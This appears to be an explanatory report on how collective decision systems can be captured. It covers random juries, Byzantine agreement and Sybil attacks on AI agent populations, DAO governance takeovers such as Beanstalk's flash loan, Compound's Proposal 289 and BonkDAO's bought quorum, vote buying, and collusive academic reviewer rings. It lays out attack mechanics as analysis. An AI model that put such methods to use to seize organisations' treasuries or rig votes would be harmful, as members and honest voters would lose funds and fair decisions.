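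### Juries drawn at random

Drawing a small jury by lot means less work for the other members, but a minority coalition may get a majority of the seats by luck. The table shows how likely this is when the jurors come from a large pool.

| Coalition's share of the pool | 3 jurors | 5 jurors | 11 jurors | 25 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | Under 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |
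| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% |

With 30% of the pool and a jury of five, for example, the coalition gets three seats 13.2% of the time, four seats 2.8% of the time and all five 0.2% of the time. A larger jury resembles the pool more closely, which helps the honest members only while they outnumber the coalition. If the coalition makes up half the pool, roughly its share in the experiment that EconoTimes reported, it has a 50% chance of winning a majority on a jury of any odd size.

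A low risk per case can add up over many cases. If a group draws a new five-member jury for each of ten cases, a coalition with 30% of the pool has an 83% chance of controlling at least one jury. With 25-member juries, the chance is 16%.

Requiring more than a simple majority creates a different problem. If four of five jurors must agree to punish an agent, the same coalition can impose a punishment by itself in only 3% of cases. But any two jurors can block a punishment, and the coalition has at least two seats in 47% of cases, so it could often protect its own members.

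The table also assumes that the coalition needs a majority of the seats, which is true only if all the honest jurors oppose it. A coalition with 30% of the pool will typically have seven or eight seats on a jury of 25. If it has seven, and each of the other 18 jurors is equally likely to vote either way, it wins 95% of the time. Large juries protect well against a coalition winning a majority of the seats, but in hard cases they are as vulnerable as any other divided group.

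### Agreement without a trusted counter

All these calculations assume that somebody counts the votes honestly. In a network of computers with no trusted counter, a dishonest member can tell some members that it voted yes and others that it voted no. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that the honest members can be sure of agreeing on what everyone said only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

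where *n* is the number of members and *f* is the number who may lie. A group of 101 can tolerate 33 liars. To tolerate 34, it would need 103 members.

A group of three can't reliably record its members' votes if even one of them lies. Suppose Ada tells Ben and Cleo her vote, and they tell each other what they heard. Ben heard "yes", but Cleo says she heard "no". Either Cleo is lying or Ada told them different things, and Ben sees the same messages in both cases. If Cleo is lying, Ben has to record "yes", because Ada is honest. He can't distinguish the cases, so he also records "yes" when Ada is the liar. By the same reasoning, Cleo then records "no", and the two honest members disagree. With a fourth member, each recipient has three reports of Ada's vote and can record the majority.

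In larger groups, the limit comes from the overlap between sets of voters. With 101 members and up to 33 liars, the group can't wait for more than 68 votes, since the liars may stay silent. Any two sets of 68 members share at least 35, so at least two of the shared members are honest and will not back contradictory results. With 34 liars, the group can wait for only 67 votes. Two sets of 67 may share only 33 members, and all of them could be liars who back a different result in each set.

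Pease and his co-authors also showed that the one-third limit disappears if members can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them. Cleo could then prove what Ada had told her. The result holds only if messages arrive within a known time. If they can take arbitrarily long, the limit applies even with signatures.

Keeping a coalition below a third of the members ensures that the honest members record the same result, but that result may not be what most of them wanted. A coalition of 20 agents out of 101 is well below a third, yet it could decide nearly every close vote.

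### When votes can be copied

So far the number of members has been fixed. A Sybil attack adds false members, which enlarges both the coalition and the group. If an owner adds 30 agents to a pool of 70 honest ones, the owner has 30% of the pool, and large juries still offer good protection. With 35, the owner has exactly one third, which breaks the one-third limit because a coalition must stay below that share. With 70, the owner has half the pool, and no jury size helps.

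In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) described the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers provide services to one another without a central server. These networks guard against failures by giving the same task to several machines, but this doesn't help if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

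The alternative to an authority is to test each member's resources, for example with a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. All members must take the test at the same time, because otherwise one machine can take it repeatedly under different names. Even then, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. The test works only if all members have similar resources and can coordinate, which is hard to arrange in a large open network.

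AI agents make the problem worse because they are so easy to copy. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods of showing that people are distinct, such as body scans, don't work for agents. It suggests tying an agent's identity to traces of its underlying model, a statement from its operator, or a deposit the owner can lose. No current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The site had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, but if the site held a vote and counted every agent, the result would depend heavily on how many agents each owner ran.

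One defence is to give new accounts' votes little weight. In *Deliberative Curation*, a new agent's vote has the lowest weight until established reviewers have approved its contributions. If that weight were a tenth of an established member's, an attacker would need ten new accounts to match one such member. This slows an attacker down, but *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that someone who creates enough agents can still outweigh the legitimate members, and that the system also needs other defences, such as rate limits.

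### Voting rules that survive false names

If nobody can keep false identities out, a designer could look for a voting rule that makes them useless. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since one extra vote can turn a defeat into a win.

Even with two options, a voting rule that lets no one gain by voting more than once can take little account of the vote count. Consider such a rule that also treats A and B alike, may use chance, and never makes anyone worse off for voting. At one vote each, A and B must each have a 50% chance of winning. A second vote for A might come from the person who cast the first, so it must not help A. It might also come from a new voter, so it must not hurt A either. A's chance is therefore still 50% at two votes to one, and repeating the argument gives 50% at 100 votes to one. Wagman and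 Conitzer (2008) report in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that the best rule of this kind elects an option that gets every vote and otherwise picks at random.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved what such rules look like for any number of options. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. Even if every voter ranks A first out of three options, A wins at most two times in three, because the draw sometimes leaves it out. With ten options, it wins at most one time in five.

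Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, weakened the requirement to cover only voters who repeat the same ballot, and considered only rules that don't use chance. If repeating a ballot never helps and voting never hurts, then a repeated ballot can't change the result, because the original voter can't prefer the result with the repeat and a second voter with the same ranking can't prefer the result without it. The winner therefore depends only on which rankings appear, and a ranking that 1,000 voters share counts no more than one that a single voter holds. They proved that no such rule can treat all options alike. For instance, with one ballot for A and one for B, the rule has to favour one of them.

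Rules that do favour an outcome can meet the requirement. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe an earlier result by Fioravanti and Massó on choosing a set of items, such as forum posts to remove, when voters judge each item on its own merits. If a rule is strategy-proof and false-name-proof, and every set of items is a possible result, then each item needs either one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen. False accounts are useless under these rules only because a single account is enough to force an item through or to block it.

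Charging for extra votes allows better rules. Wagman and Conitzer let each extra vote cost *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have some votes, their best rule gives the leading option a winning chance of

min(1, ½ + *c* × lead)

where the lead is the difference in votes. At *c* = 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance, two votes give 80%, and four make the win certain. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so it never brings in more than it costs. In a large electorate the lead is usually big enough for the majority's choice to win almost every time.

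How well this voting rule works depends on the stakes. An option is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2*c*) votes, where *c* is the cost of an extra account divided by the value of winning. If an extra account costs $1 and winning is worth $10,000 to its owner, *c* is 0.0001 and the required lead is 5,000 votes. A committee of AI agents would be too small to produce a lead anywhere near that, so its decision would be close to a coin toss.

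Coalitions weaken the protection further, because each extra vote helps all the members. Suppose A and B are tied at two votes each, with *c* = 0.15. If A's two supporters each cast one more vote, each pays 0.15, but A's chance of winning rises by 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also resists coalitions, and it responds only weakly to the number of votes. If *c* is 0.1 and each option has the support of between a third and two thirds of the voters, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate. At *c* = 0.01, it does so at least 49% of the time.

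### Protecting the status quo

Other researchers accept that false identities will influence votes, and try to limit the damage. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) propose adding virtual votes for the status quo to the real votes. The rule should prevent false identities from forcing through a change that the honest members would reject (safety), while still allowing the honest members to make changes (liveness).

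Suppose 100 accounts vote and 30 of them are false. If the false accounts and half of the 70 honest voters support a change, it wins by 65 votes to 35. Adding 30 virtual votes for the status quo makes a tie, which leaves the status quo in place. If all the honest voters want a change, it still passes by 70 votes to 60. With 34 false accounts, safety requires 34 virtual votes, and the honest voters would lose by 66 to 68 even if they all agreed. The current version of *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) puts the general limit for this approach at one third of accounts being false. The one-third limit for computers that send false messages concerns a different problem, since here the votes are counted honestly.

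Abstention lowers the limit, because the honest members who don't vote may be the ones who oppose the change. Suppose 10 accounts out of 100 are false and 30 honest members don't vote. If the 90 honest members are evenly divided and all the absentees are opponents, the change gets 55 votes to 15, so safety requires 40 virtual votes against it. A change that all 60 honest voters support would still pass, by 60 to 50. If 40 honest members don't vote, safety requires 50 virtual votes, and a change would fail by 50 to 60 even if all 50 remaining honest voters supported it.

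Meir and colleagues proved that no rule can do better when any of the honest members might abstain. Turnout in practice can be far too low for such a guarantee. They cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. The limit is less strict if abstention is random, or if absent members delegate their votes to the active voter whose views are closest to theirs.

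Virtual votes for the status quo protect bad rules as well as good ones. If a coalition has already changed the rules in its own favour, the extra votes help keep those changes in place.

### Weighting votes by money

Most DAOs allocate votes by the number of coins held rather than by person or agent. Spreading coins over many accounts or copying an agent therefore adds no votes, so an attacker has to buy or borrow coins. But this system gives the most power to the richest members. Anyone with 51% of the coins can decide every majority vote alone, and where few holders vote, as in many DAOs, a much smaller share is enough. Members who know a lot about a question but own few coins have little influence.

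A voter's influence doesn't always match its share of the votes, either. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with the European Economic Community's council of ministers in 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Since every other country had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome. By Penrose's measure, Belgium had a power of 3/16 and France 5/16, although France had twice as many votes.

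Some voting rules limit the power of the rich by giving large holders fewer votes per coin. Under a square-root rule, 100 coins carry 10 votes in one account, but 100 votes if the owner spreads them over 100 accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that rules of this type fail when anyone can open new accounts, and measures the weakness on 50 real DAO proposals. An attacker who splits a holding can take control with a tiny fraction of the honest members' money, because the rule still discounts the holdings that honest members keep together. Such a rule can therefore be easier to capture than one that counts coins. Keeping ballots private doesn't help, since the rule still applies to each account separately. The square-root rule works only if somebody checks who owns each account, and DAOs avoid that check by counting coins.

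## How have voting blocs taken over decentralized organisations?

A decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO) that allots votes by coins held doesn't have to check who its voters are, but anyone with enough money can gain a majority of the votes. Several people have done this since 2020, some with their own coins and some with borrowed ones. Blockchains keep a public record of votes, so it is usually possible to see which rule let the bloc win.

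### How a proposal becomes an action

A DAO runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that do exactly what their code specifies. They hold the DAO's money, count its votes and carry out the winning proposals. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) compares the rules of 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. In 24 of them, including Compound, members cast their votes on the blockchain itself. Compound is a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, and many other DAOs have copied its voting system. The table follows a proposal through that system, using Compound's 2024 settings.

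| Stage | What happens | Compound's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A member with enough votes submits a description and the code to run | 25,000 votes |
| Waiting period | Members read the proposal, and the contract then records how many votes each of them has | About 2 days |
| Voting | Members vote for or against, with one vote per coin | 3 days |
| Count | The proposal passes if it has a majority and enough yes votes for the quorum | 400,000 yes votes, or 4% of all coins |
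| Delay | People who object can withdraw their money | 2 days |
| Execution | Anyone can tell the contract to run the code | No further approval |

In the other 24 DAOs, members vote on a website and a few trusted people carry out the result, so those people can refuse to. At Compound, once a proposal passed, it needed no further approval. The contract runs the attached code even if it doesn't match the proposal's description.

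Members usually debate a proposal on a forum and hold an informal poll before the binding vote. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, found that almost all binding votes pass by a large margin because of these polls. But both steps are only customs, and a proposer can skip them.

Many DAOs also require coin owners to assign their votes to a delegate, either themselves or someone else, before those votes can be used. Owners who haven't done so when the contract records voting power for a proposal can't vote on it, even if the proposal alarms them.

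### What a majority costs

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), found that on average only about 5% of all coins were used to vote in the last five votes of each of 26 DAOs. Not voting is reasonable for small holders, who have to read the proposal and often pay a transaction fee to cast a vote that will almost never change the result. Uniswap, a DAO that runs a currency exchange, gets more voters in its free informal polls than in its binding votes.

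Low turnout makes a majority cheap to buy. Suppose a DAO has a million coins worth $10 each, and its members usually cast 50,000 votes. A newcomer who buys 50,001 coins for about $500,000 can outvote all the usual voters. If the DAO has $2 million in its treasury, the newcomer controls four times what the coins cost. The newcomer can also sell the coins afterwards, so the takeover costs only the trading fees and any fall in the coins' price.

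Feichtinger and colleagues therefore compared the value of each treasury with the value of the coins that had been delegated and could be used to vote. They left each DAO's own coins out of its treasury, because those would probably lose most of their value after a takeover. At one DAO, Ampleforth, the rest of the treasury was worth five times as much as all the coins that could be used to vote.

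Most large DAOs are much more expensive to take over. Falk and colleagues studied about 450 votes in four of the largest, up to December 2022.

| DAO | Average number of voters | Average share of all coins that voted |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 773 | 4.6% |

Falk and colleagues calculated that an outsider would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on coins to reverse most of these votes, assuming that nobody else changed sides. For each vote, they also ranked the voters by number of coins and counted how many of the largest it took to reach half of the votes cast. In all four DAOs, the top three or four voters could have decided almost every vote without buying any more coins, if they had agreed.

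That measures what large holders could do together, not whether they did. In February 2023, the venture capital firm a16z, one of the largest voters in Uniswap, opposed a plan to expand to another blockchain. The firm had delegated many of its votes to university clubs and other groups. Several of those groups voted for the plan, which passed.

In six of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, at least one account held more coins than all the delegated coins combined. Its owner could have gained a majority alone by delegating those coins before a vote.

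### Steem, 2020: voting with customers' coins

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold large numbers of coins that belong to their customers, and on most blockchains an exchange can vote with those coins.

Steem is a blockchain for blogging and social media. Its coin holders elect 20 "witnesses", who run the network and decide on changes to its software. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company behind Steem's main website. The purchase gave him a stake that Feichtinger and colleagues put at 30% of all coins. The witnesses feared that Sun would use this stake to choose their successors, so they changed the software to freeze his coins.

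In early March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted for Sun's candidates with coins their customers had deposited. Together with Sun's supporters, they replaced all 20 witnesses, and the new witnesses released the frozen coins.

Two rules made this possible. The software gave votes to whoever held the coins, so customers who had deposited theirs for trading had in effect handed over their votes. Each account could also vote for up to 30 candidates, with the full weight of its coins counting towards each one. A bloc with slightly more than half of the active votes could therefore win all 20 seats, whereas a proportional system would have given it 10 or 11.

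Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after customers protested. The two sides fought over the seats for weeks before Sun won control. Many users left for Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain that launched on 20 March 2020 without the coins Sun had bought.

Sun could complain that the witnesses had frozen coins he had bought, without asking the coin holders who elected them. The witnesses' complaint about the exchanges is easier to judge, because the exchanges voted with customers' coins without the customers' consent. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in October 2022, when Binance delegated votes from its customers' Uniswap coins. Binance said this was an accident and that it does not vote with customers' coins.

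### Beanstalk, 2022: votes borrowed for a moment

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. On 17 April 2022, an attacker took control of its governance with a flash loan. The borrower receives and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is reversed, so the lender needs no security.

An attacker borrowed about $1 billion, enough to obtain two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO). Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a majority of this size carry out a proposal at once. The attacker used it to take the DAO's assets through a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

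Beanstalk's contract counted whatever votes an account held at that moment, even if they were borrowed and about to be returned. An attacker could therefore reach two thirds of the votes without the broad support that Beanstalk's designers had presumably assumed this threshold would show. Nobody had time to object, because the vote and the transfer were parts of the same transaction. The attacker also avoided an ordinary buyer's risk that the coins would fall in price while they held them.

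An early warning came in October 2020, when a project called BProtocol used a flash loan to speed up its own proposal at MakerDAO, one of the oldest DAOs. BProtocol stole nothing, and MakerDAO added safeguards. The usual remedy is to record how many votes each member holds some time after the proposal appears and before voting starts, which makes a loan that lasts for one transaction useless.

Beanstalk shut down after the attack and reopened in August 2022. From then on, a group of people who jointly held the keys carried out the results of its votes.

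### Compound, 2024: attack or valid vote?

Compound recorded each holder's voting power before voting began, so a flash loan would not have worked. Attackers could still gain votes by buying coins or borrowing them for longer.

In May 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known only as Humpy, proposed that Compound put 92,000 of its coins into an investment product the group had designed. The proposal failed, as did a second in July. In a third, Proposal 289, the group asked for 499,000 coins, worth about $24 million, or 5% of Compound's treasury. It passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, as The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reported.

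Pahari and colleagues reconstructed how the group won. Over four months, 29 wallets had received about 560,000 coins through four exchanges, and the group borrowed another 118,000 through Compound itself. On the forum, members had estimated the group's holding at about 325,000, less than half the true figure. About 82% of the yes votes came in a burst that began 34 minutes before the deadline. Until then, the proposal had fewer than 120,000 yes votes, far short of the quorum. Many opponents probably expected it to fail like the first two, since each of the three proposals drew fewer votes against it than the one before.

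People who followed the vote disagreed about what to call it. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned that the group's conduct could count as a governance attack if it kept trying to take money "in clear opposition to the will of all other Compound DAO delegates". blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* also quotes his complaint that the proposer had not discussed the plan on the forum or introduced itself to the community beforehand. Humpy replied that the plan was not stealing, because Compound would invest the coins through a trust that prevented anyone from diverting them. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes in Compound, had questioned the trust's safety in an earlier post, pointing out that only the group could withdraw the coins from the product, so Compound would have to rely on the group to return them.

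The vote was valid under Compound's rules. The group had bought or borrowed its coins by ordinary means, met the quorum and won a majority. It also had a lot to lose, because 682,191 coins were worth about $33 million at that day's price, more than the grant, and would have lost value if the vote had badly damaged Compound. But the winners had awarded money to a product they controlled, and they had spread their coins over many wallets, which kept the opposition from seeing how many votes it needed. The size of the majority doesn't show whether the group captured the vote, because a bloc can buy a majority.

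Compound never paid the money. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* describes a deal that Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered on 29 July. If Humpy cancelled the proposal before it took effect, Compound would create a product that paid 30% of its current and future reserves to people who locked up their coins. If not, Compound's team would use its own keys to install a new voting contract and remove the group's voting power. Each side held a power that the other could not remove by a vote, and Humpy accepted the deal within hours.

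Compound's members later gave a small committee the power to veto proposals. In February 2026 they voted to extend that power until February 2030, as proposed in Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026).

### BonkDAO, 2026: a majority for about $4 million

BonkDAO managed a treasury of BONK, a dog-themed memecoin. On 30 June 2026, someone submitted a proposal that promised reform but also included transferring 4.43 trillion coins to a wallet the proposer controlled. The proposal passed on 6 July, and the coins left the treasury immediately. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026) reported the DAO's own estimate of the loss. Rekt's *BonkDAO* (2026), an anonymous account of the attack, valued the coins at $19.3 million at the time of the transfer.

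Anyone with 100 million coins, worth less than $500, could submit a proposal. The quorum was 1% of all coins, or about 880 billion. In the two days before the deadline, a wallet collected 882 billion, buying most of them on exchanges and borrowing the rest. Rekt put the cost at $4.4 million, while Castro (2026) put it at about $4 million in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*. The 882 billion coins were worth about $3.8 million at the price Rekt used for the treasury.

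The proposal received about 882 billion votes for and 0.7 billion against. Three wallets voted yes, and one of them cast almost all the yes votes. About 18,000 other members did not vote, although the transfer had been public for six days. In effect, the quorum set the price of the treasury. The treasury held five times as many coins as the quorum required, so a buyer who met the quorum and faced no opposition got five coins for each one bought. A higher quorum would have raised the price. BonkDAO also had no delay before the transfer, and one would have given members time to notice.

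The attacker later moved about $19 million of the coins to a new wallet that needs several keys to open. Two exchanges suspended withdrawals of BONK, and the DAO notified the police. When Rekt published its account, nobody had been charged and no money had been frozen.

An even cheaper takeover followed in September 2026, when somebody spent $20,200 on the voting coins of Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had ended active work on it in June. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that this was enough to win a vote and take control of two applications holding $9.5 million, about 470 times the price of the coins. The attacker moved $1.8 million to another blockchain before the network's operators halted it. In October, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of another DAO and about $1 million was moved, according to a researcher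 quoted in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*.

Neutron and BonkDAO both held substantial assets but got little attention from their members. When members lose interest in a project, its coin price and number of voters tend to fall, but its treasury or applications may still hold assets worth taking.

### How common each kind of attack is

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents from news reports, blog posts, papers and conversations with experts. They sorted them into four kinds.

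| Kind | What the attacker does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Token control | Votes with coins that the attacker owns, buys or borrows | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Exploits voters' habits or the websites they use, for example by disguising a proposal | 9 |
| Code and protocol | Exploits an error in the software | 9 |
| Bribery | Pays for votes without acquiring the coins | 4 |

The numbers add up to 36 because eight incidents involved more than one kind. Beanstalk, for example, combined borrowed votes with a misleading description. Half of the incidents involved control of coins, yet the security audits that DAOs commission deal almost entirely with errors in code. Such an audit would have found nothing wrong at BonkDAO, where the software worked as intended.

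Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents, asking only whether a different voting procedure would have prevented each one. They answered yes for 16, which they call governance attacks. Six of these came from errors in the voting software and ten from the acquisition of tokens. They excluded the other 12 because the fault lay elsewhere in the project, because the members had been careless, or because no voting procedure could have helped. They put bribery in the last group.

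Five of the ten acquisitions failed. According to Pahari and colleagues, in each of the five a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This power helps only if someone monitors proposals. At Yuan Finance in 2021, an attacker bought 4% of the coins and won a vote that a veto could have stopped, but nobody used it.

Voters can sometimes defeat a buyer, but another attempt may follow. In November 2023, someone bought coins in Indexed Finance and proposed to take its remaining assets. One of the founders called on members to vote, and they narrowly rejected the proposal. Six days later, a second buyer arrived with enough coins to outvote them. The members had already started a vote to lock the assets away for good, which would have left the buyer with nothing. The two sides settled for about $10,000. At Build Finance in 2022, members stopped one takeover, then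 missed a second proposal the next day and lost control of the DAO.

The 28 incidents can't show how often DAOs are attacked, since nobody knows how many small cases went unreported. The list also predates Compound's Proposal 289 and the attacks of 2026. Pahari and colleagues found that seven of the 48 DAOs they studied, including Uniswap, had all three weaknesses that the Compound group had used: people could vote with newly bought coins, a late rush of votes could decide the result, and nobody could veto it.

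### Paying for votes

An attacker who takes over an organisation by buying its coins loses money if their price falls. In vote buying, the original owner keeps the coin and sells only its vote, so the buyer gains power without bearing that loss. Writers on DAOs don't always distinguish the two. Pahari and colleagues, for instance, call the Compound group's purchase of coins "vote buying".

Buterin argued in 2017 that votes in blockchain systems can be bought very cheaply. If a member has coins worth $1,000 and a harmful proposal would halve their value, the member would lose $500 if it passed. But their vote might have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, so the expected cost of selling it is five cents, and a payment of $1 looks like a good deal. If every member reasons this way, the proposal passes and each of them loses $500.

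Delegates may also be cheap to bribe. A delegate can control millions of votes while owning few coins, and so loses little if the price falls. But Feichtinger and colleagues note that most delegates use their real names or a well-known pseudonym, and that they could lose their reputation or face criminal charges for taking a bribe.

Some vote buying happens in the open. In 2021, a proposal at Venus, a lending service, would have put a new team in charge and promised supporters coins worth $29 million. It won a majority before the developers cancelled it. At Curve, a currency exchange, members vote on which pools of money receive rewards, and other projects routinely pay them for their votes. Many participants treat this as normal business. Some services also rent out votes. Paladin Lending, for example, let owners deposit coins and collect a fee from people who used the votes. By 2024 it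 had almost no coins on offer, too few to decide a vote.

Most DAOs publish each vote as soon as a member casts it, so a vote buyer can easily confirm that the seller voted as agreed. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only Illuvium hid votes during the voting period, and even those votes became public afterwards.

When votes are bought on an open market, the other members can at least see that it is happening. In 2018, the computer scientist Philip Daian and three colleagues described a hidden kind of vote market, which they called a "Dark DAO". It would use smart contracts to pay for votes while concealing who had sold them, so that the other members could not tell that votes were being bought. A research group that included Daian's co-author Ari Juels later published working prototypes. No Dark DAO was known to be in use when Feichtinger and colleagues wrote in 2024. But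 Dark DAOs are designed to be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

### One buyer with many wallets

Most of these takeovers needed little cooperation. A single borrower took over Beanstalk. At BonkDAO, three wallets voted yes, but one supplied nearly all the votes. The 29 wallets at Compound served a single small group. One of the five people who held the keys to the group's shared wallet wrote on X that he had not known about the vote. Steem comes closest to an alliance of separate parties, since three companies voted with Sun.

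Theorists worry most about a coalition of many independent holders who together have a majority and vote to divide the treasury among themselves, leaving the others with nothing. Feichtinger and colleagues calculated that this could be profitable in a DAO whose treasury, excluding the DAO's own coins, is worth more than half as much as its delegated coins. They knew of no case of this happening. In two cases that looked similar, the minority got its share. DigixDAO's members voted to close it and return the money to all coin holders. When a large group left NounsDAO in 2023, it took only its proportional share of the treasury.

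The takeovers therefore show how much an existing bloc can do under a weak rule, but very little about whether independent parties would form a bloc, keep it secret and share the proceeds fairly. The attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to join them, because they could buy votes on an exchange. Where votes can't be traded, AI agents would have to find allies in some other way or already think alike.

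### Personal voting agents

In February 2026, Buterin proposed that people use AI agents to vote on their behalf. A personal agent would learn its owner's views from their writing, past conversations and direct instructions, and vote on every proposal. If a question was important and the agent was unsure what its owner would want, it would give the owner the relevant background and ask them.

The proposal is meant to address a shortage of attention. A large DAO has to make more decisions than its members can follow, in fields most of them don't know. Delegation saves them effort, but it concentrates power in a few delegates, and the people who chose them have little influence afterwards. In three of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, a single delegate had a majority of the delegated votes.

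Such agents might have made the attack on BonkDAO harder. The treasury held about 5% of all BONK. If agents had voted against the proposal with an equal share, the attacker would have had to acquire about as many coins as the treasury held to outvote them. The agents would not have needed special skill to spot the transfer, because the proposal listed it.

If members let AI agents vote for them, many of those agents would probably run on the same few models. Members who read a proposal for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If thousands of members use agents built on one model, a description that misleads one agent may mislead most of them, and their votes will then form a bloc that no member intended. A disguised proposal deceived human voters in 2023, when members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved a proposal that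 closely resembled an earlier one but contained code that let an attacker take over.

The bloc would not need a majority, because, as Penrose's calculation showed, a small group that always votes the same way can decide most questions on which the others are evenly split. Having agents ask their owners would help only when an agent noticed that it was unsure, and agents with the same blind spot could all be confident at once. Reaching a quorum is now a rough sign that some members have paid attention to a proposal, but agents that vote on everything would reach it every time, whether or not any person had looked at the proposal.

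## How do rings of academic reviewers work?

Researchers who want to trade favourable reviews first have to get the conference or journal to assign them to one another's papers. Without those assignments, they can't give the high scores they promised. They also can't buy votes on an exchange, as attackers have done to capture DAOs.

### How a conference assigns papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and often accept only 15–25% of them. Many of the reviewers have their own papers under review. At the largest conferences, organisers can't match papers and reviewers by hand. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the papers were assigned.

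A program compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and gives the pair a score between 0 and 1. Reviewers also bid, which means marking how willing they are to review particular papers. AAAI combined the two as

match = (text score)^*e*

where the exponent *e* depends on the bid. The table applies the formula to a reviewer whose past work is a weak match for a paper and to one whose work is a strong match.

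| Bid | Exponent | Weak match (text score 0.3) | Strong match (text score 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Not willing | 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

An eager reviewer with a weak match (0.74) therefore ranks above a reviewer with a strong match who doesn't bid (0.70).

A program then looks for the assignments with the highest total, while giving each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. In 2026 AAAI also added some randomness and penalties for suspicious pairings. Bids still mattered a great deal. More than half of the 16,010 reviewers who bid positively on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on.

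Organisers also rule out reviewers with a conflict of interest, such as close ties to an author, but they depend on people to declare their conflicts. The *Peer-review Ethics* rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) require reviewers to do so and forbid collusion and false identities.

| Step | What the organisers take on trust |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | The person who signs up is the researcher whose publications they list |
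| Conflicts of interest | Reviewers declare their ties to authors |
| Bidding | A bid reflects interest and expertise |
| Text similarity | Nobody has tailored a profile or a paper to produce a match |
| Review | The score reflects the quality of the paper |
| Discussion | Authors don't know who their reviewers are and can't put pressure on them |

Bids are the easiest of these to abuse, since they take little effort and nobody can check whether a reviewer is interested. A conference could instead rely on text similarity alone, which organisers have generally considered safe from collusion. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah) tested this with data on 3,123 papers and 7,900 reviewers from the 2023 NeurIPS conference. It simulated an author and a reviewer who each adjusted the text that the program compares. Of the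 reviewers who had ranked 1,001st for a paper, 67% moved into the top five, although they did not work on similar topics.

Two changes made the matching harder to manipulate. When each reviewer's profile had to include ten past papers, only 19% of attempts reached the top five. In a separate comparison, 49% of attempts succeeded when the program used a reviewer's single most similar paper, and 32% when it averaged over all of the reviewer's papers. The experiment shows that matching by text similarity can be manipulated, but not that any real ring has done this.

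### Rings and false reviewers on record

The computer scientist Michael Littman drew attention to rings in 2021 by describing one at an AI conference. Its members told one another the titles of their papers, although reviewers were not supposed to know who wrote each paper. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review those papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Members who got the assignments wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied the people who made the final decisions. Members occasionally sent threatening emails to other reviewers.

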